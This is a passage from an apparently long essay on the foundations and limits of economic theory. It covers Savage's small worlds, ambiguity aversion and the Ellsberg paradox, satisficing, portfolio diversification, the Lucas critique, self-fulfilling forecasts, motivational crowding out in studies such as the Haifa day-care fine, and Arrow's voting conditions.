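- acts, each of which gives her a definite consequence in every state.

In Savage's example, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten:

| Act | If the egg is good | If the egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, and five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelette, and a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, and a saucer to wash |
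| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, and a good egg wasted | Five-egg omelette |

If her preferences among acts satisfy Savage's axioms, she chooses as if she were maximising expected utility with her own probabilities for the states.

Savage dealt with complications by adding to the lists of states and acts. If the cook does not know whether one rotten egg spoils an omelette, she has four states to consider instead of two. If she could make toast instead, then "break it into the bowl, and make toast if it is rotten" becomes a separate act. In this way, a chain of decisions can become a single choice of a plan.

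### Look before you leap

Savage summed up this approach with the proverb "look before you leap", and contrasted it with "you can cross that bridge when you come to it". Taken to the extreme, the first proverb would require a person to choose a single plan for the rest of their life, with instructions for every possible state of the world. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" because nobody could come close to doing it. He thought people could not even plan a picnic or play chess that way.

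He therefore meant people to apply the theory in small worlds, decision problems in which they have listed every relevant possibility in advance. He could not give a general rule for choosing a small world, and thought the choice took judgement and experience.

A badly chosen small world can mislead an economist even if the person's choices are perfectly consistent. Suppose a woman thinks a dry summer and a wet one equally likely, and can win a convertible by guessing which it will be. The car is worth three times as much to her in a dry summer, so she bets on a dry one. She likes this bet as much as a lottery ticket with a 75% chance of winning the car. An economist who assumes she values the car equally in either case will conclude that she thinks a dry summer 75% likely. Savage showed that choices in a small world can satisfy all his axioms and still imply the wrong probabilities.

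The British economist Ken Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, uses Savage's restriction to argue against Bayesianism, the view that Savage's axioms apply to every decision. Bayesians revise their probabilities by Bayes' rule when they learn something. For example, someone who learns that a fair die shows an odd number should raise the probability that it shows three or less from one half to two thirds. To use the rule, Bayesians need starting probabilities, which they call a prior.

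Binmore reads Savage as expecting people to arrive at a prior rather than begin with one. A person should imagine everything she might learn, ask herself what she would then believe, and adjust these snap judgements until they are consistent. She can work out a prior only after doing this, and Bayes' rule merely saves her from remembering all the adjusted judgements. In a large world she cannot imagine everything she might learn, so she has no such reason to follow the rule.

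Binmore compares Bayesians who ignore this limit to people who do geometry as if the earth were flat. The angles of a triangle in a field add up to almost exactly 180 degrees, but those of a triangle with corners at the north pole and two points on the equator can add up to 270. Mill had used Euclid to defend reasoning from definitions that nothing fits exactly. Binmore's comparison implies that anyone who reasons this way also has to know where it stops working.

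Outside a small world, a person may not know what the possible outcomes are, may not know how likely they are, or may be unable to work out the best choice. Solving one of these problems may not solve the others.

### Knight, Keynes and a cricket match

In 1921 the American economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure with probabilities, from uncertainty, which they cannot. Daniel Ellsberg summarises Knight's view in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*: uncertainty arises when people neither know nor can calculate how often a type of event happens, or when the event or decision is unique. Knight thought uncertainty explained profit, since firms cannot insure against it as they can against risk.

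John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that some probabilities have no numerical value. In 1937 he gave as examples the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead, and wrote, "We simply do not know." He thought investors in this position mostly assume that things will go on as they are.

The British philosopher Frank Ramsey replied to Keynes in 1926 that we can measure people's beliefs by the bets they accept. Ellsberg supported this reply with an example from the economist George Shackle. Two cricket captains agree to throw a die, with Australia batting first if it shows a one and England otherwise. Shackle held that we can only say that we do not know who will bat first. Ellsberg answered that he would bet on England and offer good odds. If people also bet consistently on wars and copper prices, an observer could calculate the probabilities they assign to these events,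 and Knight's distinction would not affect their behaviour.

### The Ellsberg paradox

In the same article of 1961, Ellsberg described a case in which people do not bet that way. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball at random, and each bet pays in dollars:

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| On red | 100 | 0 | 0 |
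| On black | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| On red or yellow | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| On black or yellow | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Ellsberg found that people very often prefer red to black, and black or yellow to red or yellow. Let *r*, *b* and *y* be the probabilities such a person gives to the colours, and set the utility of 100 dollars at 1 and of nothing at 0. Her choices then imply:

*r > b*;

*b + y > r + y*, so *b > r*.

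No probabilities satisfy both. Dislike of risk cannot explain the pattern, because every bet has the same two possible payoffs. If a yellow ball is drawn, the two bets in each pair pay the same, so by the reasoning Savage applied to the Allais problem, the payoff for yellow should not affect the choice.

Ellsberg put such questions to economists and statisticians informally, not in a controlled experiment. Some of them obeyed the axioms. Others, including Savage when Ellsberg last tested him, broke them and still wanted to after thinking it over. Knight had predicted that a man who did not know the mixture of two colours in an urn would have to bet as if they were equally likely, and this prediction failed as well.

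A bettor who can choose her own colour can toss a coin to decide between black and yellow. Her chance of winning is then one in three however many balls are black, the same as if she bet on red. This is a good argument against paying extra to bet on red. But a firm deciding whether to launch an unfamiliar product seldom has an opposite bet that would offset the unknown odds.

Many experimenters have confirmed Ellsberg's pattern, which economists call ambiguity aversion. Binmore cites three studies that found little of it, including one of his own. He thinks this was mainly because they made it hard for participants to suspect the experimenter of rigging the draw. In another study, just asking people whether they trusted the experimenter made them more averse to ambiguity. Some of the aversion may therefore be caution about whoever is offering the bet.

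### Planning for the worst

In 1989 Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed a theory that fits Ellsberg's pattern. In it, a person may hold a set of probability distributions instead of one. She calculates the expected utility of an act under each of them, takes the lowest result as the act's value, and chooses the act with the highest value. Economists call this the maxmin rule.

If she considers every mixture of black and yellow balls possible, the rule gives:

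| Bet | Lowest chance of winning | When this happens |
|---|---|---|
| On red | 1/3 | Always |
| On black | 0 | No ball is black |
| On red or yellow | 1/3 | No ball is yellow |
| On black or yellow | 2/3 | Always |

She therefore chooses red from the first pair and black or yellow from the second.

Gilboa and Schmeidler weakened the independence axiom so that it applies only when the option mixed into both alternatives is equally good in every state. They also assumed that if a person finds two acts equally good, she finds a mixture of them at least as good as either. For example, an even mixture of a bet on black and a bet on yellow has a one-in-three chance of winning whatever the urn contains, while either bet alone might have no chance. They proved that a person's preferences satisfy these and some more familiar conditions if and only if they follow the maxmin rule for some set of probability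 distributions.

The rule can be unreasonably cautious. Someone who considers every mixture possible would take a certain dollar over a bet that pays 100 dollars if the ball is black. She could avoid this by using a smaller set of distributions, but the theorem provides no test for what evidence would justify leaving one out. Ellsberg had suggested a milder rule, an average of the worst case and the person's best estimate, weighted by her confidence in the estimate. If her best estimate for black is one in three and she gives it half the weight, the bet's utility to her is a sixth of the prize's.

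### A beetle nobody had heard of

Every rule for the urn relies on knowing that the balls are red, black or yellow. A farmer might plan her planting around a 70% chance of a dry summer and a 30% chance of a wet one. A beetle that no one in the district has heard of could then destroy a neighbour's crop. She would not have given the beetle even a low probability, because she would not have thought of it.

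Adding "anything else" to her list would not protect her. Savage's theory requires her to know what each act would lead to in each state, and she cannot know what planting wheat leads to if anything may happen. Bayes' rule does not help either. If she gives a possibility zero probability, no evidence can raise it, because each update multiplies by that zero.

Binmore suggests that after such a surprise she could keep her old probabilities and give the new event a lower and an upper probability. If the beetle can survive only in wet summers, its upper probability is 30%. Its lower probability is zero, because nothing she had listed guarantees a beetle. She then values her options using an average of the two figures. She can use this method to reason about beetles once she has seen one, but not to predict the next surprise. Binmore remarks that nobody would say Isaac Newton should have considered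 whether a photon can be in two places at once.

### Good enough moves

Chess players know every possible outcome, and the game involves no chance. But if each player has about 30 legal moves at every turn, looking five moves ahead for both sides means considering about 590 trillion sequences. Even computer programs that beat every human player search only a small part of the game.

From the 1950s, Herbert Simon argued that people in such situations satisfice. They decide what would be good enough and take the first option they find that meets this standard. They raise the standard if good options turn up easily and lower it if none do. A chess player, for example, examines a few promising moves and plays one that leads to a clearly better position. Simon used the term bounded rationality for sensible choice by people with limited knowledge and powers of calculation.

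Economists can reply that satisficing is just maximising with the cost of searching included. Suppose a weaver is selling her loom, offers are spread evenly between 0 and 100 euros, and each further offer costs her 2 euros. If she holds an offer of *x* euros, one more offer will improve on it by an average of (100 − *x*)²/200 euros. When *x* is 80, this average gain equals the 2-euro cost, so her best plan is to accept the first offer of 80 euros or more.

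But she can calculate that figure only if she knows how the offers are spread, which she doesn't need to know to satisfice. Deciding how long to spend on a calculation also takes calculation, so a person who tried to optimise everything would never begin. Simon's account, however, predicts little until someone finds out what standard people set and in what order they look at their options.

### Equal shares against fourteen models

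An investor who can do all the arithmetic may still do better with a simple rule. In 1952 the American economist Harry Markowitz showed how to find the portfolio with the highest expected return for a given amount of risk. His method requires the expected return and variance of each asset, and the covariance of each pair, which measures how closely their returns move together. For 25 assets, an investor needs 25 expected returns, 25 variances and 300 covariances, or 350 numbers in all. For 50 assets, the total is 1,325.

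DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared 14 models of this kind with dividing the money equally. They estimated the models' inputs from past returns and judged each portfolio by its later returns. Across seven datasets, no model was consistently better than equal division. They calculated that optimisation would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to outperform equal division with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50.

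The reason is estimation error. Suppose two funds both earn on average 0.5% a month more than a safe account. Their returns are independent, with a standard deviation of 5%. After ten years of monthly data, an estimate of either average typically misses by 5/√120, or 0.46 percentage points, almost as large as the average itself. An investor could easily estimate 0.8% for one fund and 0.2% for the other.

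Markowitz's method would then put 80% of the money she invests in these funds into the one that happened to do well. This portfolio earns no more on average than equal shares would, and its standard deviation is 4.1% instead of 3.5%. She needs four times as much data to halve the error in her estimates, and the funds may have changed by the time she has it. Equal division is also wrong whenever the funds really differ, but chance differences in past returns don't affect it.

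Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, repeated the comparison with data up to 2023. The table gives the monthly Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above a safe rate divided by the standard deviation, for three of their six datasets:

| Assets | Equal shares | Optimised on the previous ten years | Optimised with hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
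| Ten US industries and the US market | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.55 |
| Eight countries and a world index | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Twenty groups of US shares and four other portfolios | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

The last column shows how much an investor could gain if she knew the right numbers. In the first two rows, estimating them left her worse off than not doing so, but in the third she did much better by optimising. More strategies than in the original study beat equal shares in at least one case, though none did so in every case.

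A defender of optimisation can fairly reply that these investors optimised badly, because they treated their estimates as facts. This reply leads to practical advice. *Optimal Portfolio Size* (2025) explains that in theory more assets can only help, but in practice an investor has to estimate more numbers for them, which is a reason to hold fewer. However, to allow for errors in her estimates, she also has to estimate how large those errors are, so the problem remains.

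### Whether to state a probability anyway

A strong Bayesian reply to Knight and Keynes is that people have to act whether or not they know the probabilities. Suppose a minister can pay 10 million euros for a barrier that would prevent 100 million euros of flood damage. If only money matters, she should build it when the chance of a flood is above 10%. She has to judge whether it is above 10% even if she refuses to state a probability, and refusing hides her judgement from people who might have corrected it.

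The British economists John Kay and Mervyn King rejected this approach for large worlds in their book *Radical Uncertainty* (2020). *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), by Leonard Savage's son Sam Savage, sets out their case to answer it. Kay and King accept that Leonard Savage and Markowitz were careful about the limits of their theories, but complain that later economists ignored those limits. They argue that models built on past data cannot predict wars, recessions or inventions. People should instead ask "What is going on here?" and answer with a narrative, using several models where they help. On this view, an invented probability can be worse than none because people may mistake it for knowledge.

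Sam Savage agrees that nobody can model a whole economy as if it were a dice game. But he compares small models to paper aeroplanes, which teach more about flight than a realistic toy that cannot fly. He also warns that people who rely on narratives without understanding probability make elementary mistakes, such as calculating with averages. For example, if a baker's customers want either 50 or 150 loaves a day, with equal probability, average demand is 100. But if she bakes 100 loaves a day, she sells only 75 on average, because she runs out on the busy days.

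The minister's choice supports the Bayesians, since she can list the outcomes and their costs. But it shows only whether she thinks the probability is above or below 10%. To infer exact probabilities from people's choices, a Bayesian must assume they will always take one side or the other of any bet, and Binmore doubts that any financier has ever felt obliged to do that. Kay and King have the better argument about an economy decades ahead, because nobody can say which events to assign probabilities to.

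### The perfect optimiser as a limit

Some economists treat limited attention as the normal case and derive economic man from it. Building on work that the American economist Christopher Sims began, Bhandari (2026), in *Choice at Finite Capacity*, describes a person who can process only a limited amount of information. She has habits, and departing from them takes information that she must pay for in effort. If she makes the best trade-off between this cost and the value of her choices, she takes option *a* with probability

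*q(a) = p₀(a) × e^(βU(a)) ÷ Z*,

where *p₀(a)* is how often she would choose it from habit, *U(a)* is its value to her, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number *β* is higher when information is cheaper for her.

Suppose the weaver would choose the factory over the mill only 10% of the time from habit, although it is worth one unit of utility more to her:

| *β* | Chance that she chooses the factory |
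|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 5 | 94% |
| 10 | 99.96% |

When *β* is zero, the shopper acts purely from habit, and as *β* grows without limit, she becomes the textbook perfect optimiser. Bhandari shows that the usual theory of demand follows in that limit. One part of the theory holds at any capacity, which is that if a good becomes more expensive and the shopper receives enough money to compensate her, she buys less of it on average, provided that her budget still limits what she buys. As with Becker's random shoppers, this does not require rational preferences.

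This makes economic man more like Friedman's ball falling in a vacuum than his calculating leaf, because an economist can gradually lower *β* and see how much a prediction changes. But the person in the model still uses her limited capacity optimally. Working out how to do that is itself a hard problem, and Simon's objection to optimising the search applies to her too. She also needs a complete list of options. If she has never thought of an option, its *p₀* is zero, and she will not choose it however large *β* becomes.

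## When people respond to the model or to the policy built on it

An economist who advises a government or publishes a forecast cannot be sure that doing so will leave people's behaviour unchanged. People can read what economists write about them, and they can adapt to a policy even if they have never heard of the theory behind it. By contrast, an astronomer who publishes the orbit of Mars does not change it, and Savage's cook could list her states of the world knowing that nothing she said would make the egg rotten.

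### The Lucas critique

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the American economist Robert Lucas argued that governments were misusing statistical models of the economy. The equations in these models describe how people save, invest and set prices. These decisions depend partly on what people expect, and a new policy gives them reason to expect something different. The policy therefore changes the equations economists use to predict its effects.

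Inflation and unemployment are the standard example. Suppose that, as in Friedman's account of 1968, only unexpected inflation lowers unemployment, and that the unemployment rate in per cent is

*5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)*.

For years inflation has varied between 1% and 3%, and everyone has expected 2%. An economist who looks only at inflation and unemployment finds that the formula unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation fits her records perfectly. She tells the government that 8% inflation would cut unemployment to 2%.

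| | Inflation | Expected inflation | Unemployment | Her prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the policy | 2% | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| First year of the policy | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Once people expect 8% | 8% | 8% | 5% | 2% |
| First year back at low inflation | 2% | 8% | 8% | 5% |

In Lucas's own version, the 0.5 would change too. Each seller sees the price of her own goods but not the general price level. If demand for her goods and the general price level have contributed equally to the variance of her price, she attributes half of an unexpected rise to demand and produces more. If the government's policy triples the variance of the general price level, she attributes only a quarter of the rise to demand and responds half as strongly.

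Lucas accepted that the models forecast well a few months ahead. Forecasters kept them accurate by adjusting the equations whenever recent predictions had all been too high or all too low. But he denied that this success was evidence that the models could predict the effects of a new policy.

The errors can be large. The economists Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson estimated the effect of a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Their method implicitly assumed that firms expected the credit to last, but firms that expect to lose it have a reason to buy while it is available. Lucas calculated that if credits typically last one year and then disappear for five, the effect could be about 4.5 times as large, though he thought a better treatment of delays would probably reduce that figure.

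His remedy was more rational-agent modelling, in which economists would work out how people's best decisions depend on the government's rule for setting policy, and then compare rules that the public understands. He did not assume that people recognise a new policy instantly. He thought economists could predict people's reactions only if economists and the public had the same view of the policy, so policymakers would have to take citizens "into their confidence".

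Grossman's *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* reports an argument by Thomas Cooley, Stephen LeRoy and Neil Raymon that this remedy is open to Lucas's own objection. The people in such a model usually treat the current rule as permanent, until the economist changes it to study the effect. But if governments do change their rules, rational people would already have allowed for that.

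Lucas's warning is sound, but economists cannot use it to predict how much their equations will shift. Keynesian economists who looked for such shifts generally concluded that the high inflation and unemployment of the 1970s had other causes. The remedy also assumes that people respond to a new policy by choosing optimally with accurate expectations, which does not follow from the warning.

### Whether a published forecast can come true

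In 1928 Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible, because people would react to any forecast published with authority and so change the outcome. The sociologist Robert Merton later popularised the term self-fulfilling prophecy for a belief that is false at first but becomes true because people act on it, such as a rumour that starts a bank run. A forecast can also prove false because people act on it. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a traffic service that predicts a quiet road, which drivers then fill.

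In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, answered Morgenstern with a proof. Suppose that some voters like to support the underdog, so that a candidate's share of the vote is 70% minus a quarter of whatever share a pollster publishes:

| Published forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| 0% | 70% |
| 40% | 60% |
| 56% | 56% |
| 60% | 55% |
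| 100% | 45% |

A forecast of 60% fails because people react to it, but a forecast of 56% comes true after they have reacted.

A graph can show why such a forecast exists for other reactions too. With the forecast along the bottom and the result up the side, both running from 0% to 100%, correct forecasts lie on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The result cannot be below 0% or above 100%, so the curve of results starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it. If the curve is continuous, meaning it can be drawn without lifting the pencil, it must meet the diagonal somewhere. Mathematicians call this a fixed point, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the argument to forecasts of several quantities at once.

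The wheat forecast of 4 euros is also a fixed point, because the farmers' planting made it correct. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) traces Muth's theory of rational expectations to these proofs, and adds that Modigliani and Simon themselves had a low opinion of his theory.

The proof fails if people's reactions to a forecast change abruptly. Suppose a candidate gets 55% if the forecast is 50% or lower, but 45% if it is any higher, because her supporters then think she is safe and stay at home. No forecast can be correct in this case. Critics such as Richard Henshel have concluded that real reactions are rarely continuous enough for the proof to apply.

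Even where a correct forecast exists, it can be hard to find. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster in the original proof must know exactly how people react, including how far they believe her. Sometimes she can find the correct forecast by trial and error. If the pollster publishes 60% and then uses each result as her next forecast, the results are 55%, 56.25% and 55.94%, and they soon settle at 56%. But if voters moved by more than one point for each point in the forecast, her errors would grow.

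There may also be several correct forecasts. In a bank run, either "nobody will withdraw" or "everybody will withdraw" can come true if depositors believe it. Palacio-Vera shows that when people do what they expect others to do, a forecaster who could not have predicted the outcome privately can still make a correct public forecast. People's belief in the forecast determines what happens, so the forecaster's main difficulty is getting them to believe it.

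Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, proved that under uncertainty a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives an efficient way to find forecasts that are right on average, even when a small change in the forecast causes a large change in people's reactions. The method allows random forecasts. The pollster whose candidate gets either 55% or 45% could publish 50% in half of many similar elections and slightly more in the rest, and the results would average 50%. She learns from repeated cases, and needs about four times as many to halve the method's guaranteed limit on her error. The method is therefore better suited to a hospital predicting illness in thousands of patients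 than to a pollster forecasting one general election.

Perdomo also proves that a forecast can be right on average and still be useless. Suppose each bank fails with the probability that a forecaster publishes. If she publishes 50% for every bank, half of them fail, as predicted, but her forecasts do not help anyone tell which banks will fail. If she had published zero for every bank, she would have been equally correct and none would have failed.

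### The day-care fine in Haifa

Lucas supposed that a policy changes people's expectations but not their motives. Their motives may change too, as Frey suggested in his example of the boy whose parents start paying him for chores. When a payment or penalty weakens people's other reasons for doing something, economists call it motivational crowding out.

The best-known case comes from Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*. In 1998 they studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents were late. After four weeks, six centres chosen at random introduced a fine of 10 shekels per child, about 2.70 dollars, for a delay of ten minutes or more. A babysitter at the time earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The centres cancelled the fine after week 16. The average number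 of late pick-ups per centre each week was:

| | Weeks 1–4, no fine | Weeks 5–16, fine in six centres | Weeks 17–20, no fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres that introduced the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres that did not | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness rose in all six centres and stayed high after the fine ended. The popular explanation is that parents had felt obliged to be on time, and the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy.

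Gneezy and Rustichini preferred an explanation that does not require anyone's motives to change. The contract did not say what would happen to parents who were often late, so parents might have feared that the centre would expel their child. They could infer from the small fine that nothing worse would happen, and they still knew this after the fine was removed. Perfectly selfish parents could have reasoned this way. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a small fine can backfire, but much weaker evidence that money destroyed a sense of duty.

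Ten centres in one city are also a small sample, and later results differ. In online surveys that adapted the day-care story, people said a fine would make them late less often, though they may not know how they would behave. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, examined a real fine in Asnières-sur-Seine, a town near Paris with 32 municipal centres. Late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013, after the fine began.

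Asnières had involved parents in designing the penalty and had explained how lateness burdened the staff. Its fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude children as a last resort. Deschamps and Pénin credit all these features for the result, but nobody can tell which one mattered, because there was no comparison group and Asnières differed from Haifa in so many ways. The threat of exclusion alone would explain the result if Gneezy and Rustichini are right about what parents feared.

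Other fines work as the textbook predicts. *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection* (Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote, 2001) found that drivers ran far fewer red lights after fines rose. Some of its evidence also came from Israel. Drivers already faced a fine for running a red light, so a higher one gave them no reason to think that they could now pay for permission to do it.

### Paying a village to accept nuclear waste

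In 1993 Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed about 300 residents of Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village that the authorities were considering as a nuclear waste site. 50.8% said they would accept the site. The researchers then asked the same people whether they would accept it if parliament paid every resident, offering sums from about 2,200 to 6,500 dollars a year. Acceptance fell to 24.6%. When the researchers raised the offer to those who had refused, only one person changed their mind.

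Frey and Oberholzer-Gee (1997) concluded that the offer had weakened people's sense of civic duty. But residents might also have taken a large payment as a sign of danger, or disliked appearing to accept a bribe. The payments were hypothetical, and everyone was asked first about the version without payment, which could have affected their second answer.

NEI Magazine reported that in a 2002 vote, the village, which stood to gain financially, favoured a test tunnel for the project, but the canton of Nidwalden rejected it with 57.5% against. The vote shows that the villagers were willing to accept a site that came with compensation. This contrasts with the survey but does not refute it, since nobody knows how they would have voted without the money.

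*Does financial compensation increase the acceptance of power lines?* (2017) describes a better-designed survey experiment in Germany that randomly assigned people to different offers. Payments to the community had no effect on acceptance, and personal payments lowered it. This makes it less likely that the order of the questions produced the Swiss result, but it leaves open whether payment weakened people's sense of duty or made them suspect hidden harm.

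Evidence from other fields is mixed. Chao (2017), in *Demotivating incentives and motivation crowding out in charitable giving*, reported that offering donors a gift could reduce donations, and another team replicated the effect in 2024. But Vorlaufer, Engel and colleagues, in *Payments for ecosystem services did not crowd out pro-environmental behavior*, found no such harm in a long-term experiment with conservation payments in Uganda. Officials therefore cannot assume either result without testing the incentive on the people concerned.

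### Laws for knaves

In the early 1740s the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that, in designing a constitution, "every man ought to be supposed a knave" who pursues only his private interest. He knew this was a fiction, because most people are better than that, and he found it strange that a maxim could be "true in politics, which is false in fact". His explanation was that people behave worse in a party than alone, because their own side will approve of whatever serves its interests.

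The maxim resembles the maxmin rule for Ellsberg's urn, since both are ways of preparing for the worst case. If officials turn out to be honest, the precautions seem to do little harm.

The American economist Samuel Bowles replied in *The Moral Economy* (2016) that this holds only if incentives leave people's better motives intact. Suppose that ten parents in a hundred are habitually late. A fine makes eight of them punctual, but fifteen of the previously punctual parents now feel free to come late, so the number of late parents rises from 10 to 17 in a hundred.

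Bowles wants governments to keep using incentives, but to design them to support people's sense of what is right. His examples include Ireland's 2002 tax on plastic bags, which followed a publicity campaign about litter. Within weeks, shoppers were using over 90% fewer bags.

Hume's advice is still strong for a treasury or an army, where one knave can do enormous damage. Bowles's argument is stronger where an institution depends on many small acts of goodwill that nobody can monitor, such as a teacher's patience or an honest tax return.

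### The name of a game

If a policy can teach people to behave more like economic man, a theory might too. In a simple test published in 2004, Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had Stanford students play the same repeated prisoner's dilemma, but called it the Community Game for some and the Wall Street Game for others. About two thirds cooperated in the first round of the Community Game, and about one third in the Wall Street Game. Dormitory advisers had picked out students they thought especially likely or unlikely to cooperate, but these reputations did not predict whether the students cooperated.

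The game's name may have changed what players wanted, or only what they expected from each other. Tore Ellingsen and colleagues tested these two explanations in 2012. They also found more cooperation in a Community Game than in a Stock Market Game when both players chose at once. The difference disappeared when the second player could see the first player's choice before responding. If the name had made people more generous, it should have affected them there too. It seems instead to have helped them guess what a stranger would do.

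### The formula that traders adopted

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo found a case in finance where the use of a theory may have helped make it true. A stock option gives its owner the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price until a certain date. In 1973, the year the Chicago Board Options Exchange opened, Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for pricing options. It uses the current share price, the fixed price, the time left, the interest rate and the share's volatility, or how much its price fluctuates.

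The Black-Scholes formula for pricing options assumes, among other things, that trading costs nothing and that anyone can borrow freely. Neither was true in 1973, and early option prices often differed considerably from the formula's. Traders then began to carry printed sheets of the formula's prices onto the exchange floor, buying options that were priced below them and selling options that were priced above them. By the late 1970s, market prices were usually within a few per cent of the formula's. Trading costs had also fallen, which made the formula's assumptions more realistic.

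This is better evidence that a theory changed a market than that it changed human nature, because the traders had always wanted to make money. Prices might also have approached the formula anyway as traders gained experience, and they moved away from it after the stock market crash of October 1987. According to the formula, all options on the same share should imply the same volatility, but after the crash traders began to charge persistently more for protection against large falls. They kept using the formula, but with a different volatility for each option.

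### What economics does to its students

In 1981 Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames reported that graduate students of economics put 20% of their money into a common fund, while other participants put in 49%. But many of the others were still at secondary school, so the groups differed in more than their knowledge of economics.

Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan found a similar gap in 1993. In a prisoner's dilemma played for money, economics students refused to cooperate 60% of the time and other students 39%. To find out whether teaching was responsible, the researchers also asked students at the beginning and end of a term what they would do in situations such as finding a lost envelope of cash. Students in a microeconomics class that emphasised game theory shifted towards less honest answers more than astronomy students did. But the students had chosen their own classes and were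 only describing what they would do.

Anthony Yezer and colleagues left real envelopes, each containing 10 dollars and an address, in university classrooms. They reported in 1996 that finders returned 56% of those left in economics classes but 31% of those left in other classes. The researchers could not tell who picked up an envelope or why, but the result fits badly with the claim that studying economics makes people dishonest.

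Students at the University of Zurich decide every term whether to give to two funds for other students. Frey and Stephan Meier found in 2003 that economics and business students gave less even before they had attended a lecture, and that the gap did not widen as they studied. This points to selection, meaning that less generous people are more likely to choose these subjects. Yoram Bauman and Elaina Rose found in 2011 that economics majors at the University of Washington also gave less, with no sign that courses had changed them, but that students of other subjects gave less after taking economics.

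Daniele Girardi and colleagues, including Bowles, assessed students before and after four intermediate microeconomics courses and compared them with students who took none of the courses. Some of the measures used decisions with real money. Although the courses differed in content, the researchers found no discernible effect on how selfish students were or how selfish they thought others were. So selection explains the gap better than teaching does. But students on an intermediate course have usually studied some economics already, so the comparison would miss any effect of their first lessons.

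## From individual preferences to a public decision

Suppose an economist had a model that described everyone correctly and predicted the effects of each policy, including how people would react to it. A government using the model would still have to decide which results it wanted, and what to do when a policy helped some people and harmed others.

### Facts and precepts

In his 1836 essay, Mill distinguished a science, which consists of truths, from an art, which consists of rules for action. Political economy is a science, so it cannot itself tell a nation how to become rich, although anyone who gives such advice needs to know it. Mill later described how science and art fit together in *A System of Logic*. A legislator chooses an end, such as cheaper bread. Scientists investigate what would bring it about, and the legislator then considers whether it can be done. Mill wrote that a scientist,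 merely as such, is "not an adviser for practice", because an argument for a law needs a premise that some end is desirable, and science cannot supply that premise.

The British economist Lionel Robbins (1932) applied this strictly to economics. He was sure that a minimum wage above the market level causes unemployment, but he denied that economists could condemn it for that reason. If people think ending very low pay is worth the lost jobs, nothing in economics contradicts them. Many later studies have found that moderate minimum wages eliminate few jobs, so Robbins was too confident about the facts, but his distinction between predicting a policy's effects and judging them still holds. People who agree on how many jobs a law will eliminate can still disagree about whether that is too many, although Friedman thought most policy disputes come from different predictions.

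*Ethics and the Science of Economics* (2011) argues that Robbins was less neutral than he appeared, because his focus on reaching ends at the lowest cost implicitly recommended another end, having as much wealth as possible. The objection is a fair warning about reports that count only money. Robbins himself, however, refused to call a tariff on wheat uneconomical if its purpose was to secure food in wartime, unless the same security was available for less.

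Mill thought the missing premise was that the happiness of mankind, or rather of all sentient beings, is the ultimate standard for all practical rules. To apply this standard, a government has to compare one person's happiness with another's, and Robbins denied that science could do this. He imagined a visitor who insists that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower caste. We could call the visitor hateful, Robbins wrote, but we could not show by observation that he was wrong. Robbins was willing to assume that people have equal capacities for satisfaction, as long as nobody called this a scientific finding.

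### A vote that goes in a circle

A government that cannot compare satisfactions can still ask people to rank the options and then count votes. Suppose a village can afford a clinic, a bus service or a road, and its three voters rank them as follows:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaver | Clinic | Bus | Road |
| Baker | Bus | Road | Clinic |
| Farmer | Road | Clinic | Bus |

The weaver and the farmer prefer the clinic to the bus. The weaver and the baker prefer the bus to the road. But the baker and the farmer prefer the road to the clinic. The majority's preferences run in a circle even though each voter's ranking is consistent. The French mathematician Condorcet described this problem in 1785.

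Whoever sets the order of voting can then choose the result. If the village first votes between the clinic and the bus, the clinic wins and then loses to the road. If it starts with the bus and the road, the clinic wins in the end. If it starts with the road and the clinic, the bus wins in the end.

In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other procedure would do better. He set out conditions that a method of turning individual rankings into a social ranking should meet. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives them, they are:

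- the method works whatever rankings people happen to have;
- it always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle;
- if everyone prefers one option to another, the social ranking does too;
- there is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences the social ranking always follows, whatever the others want;
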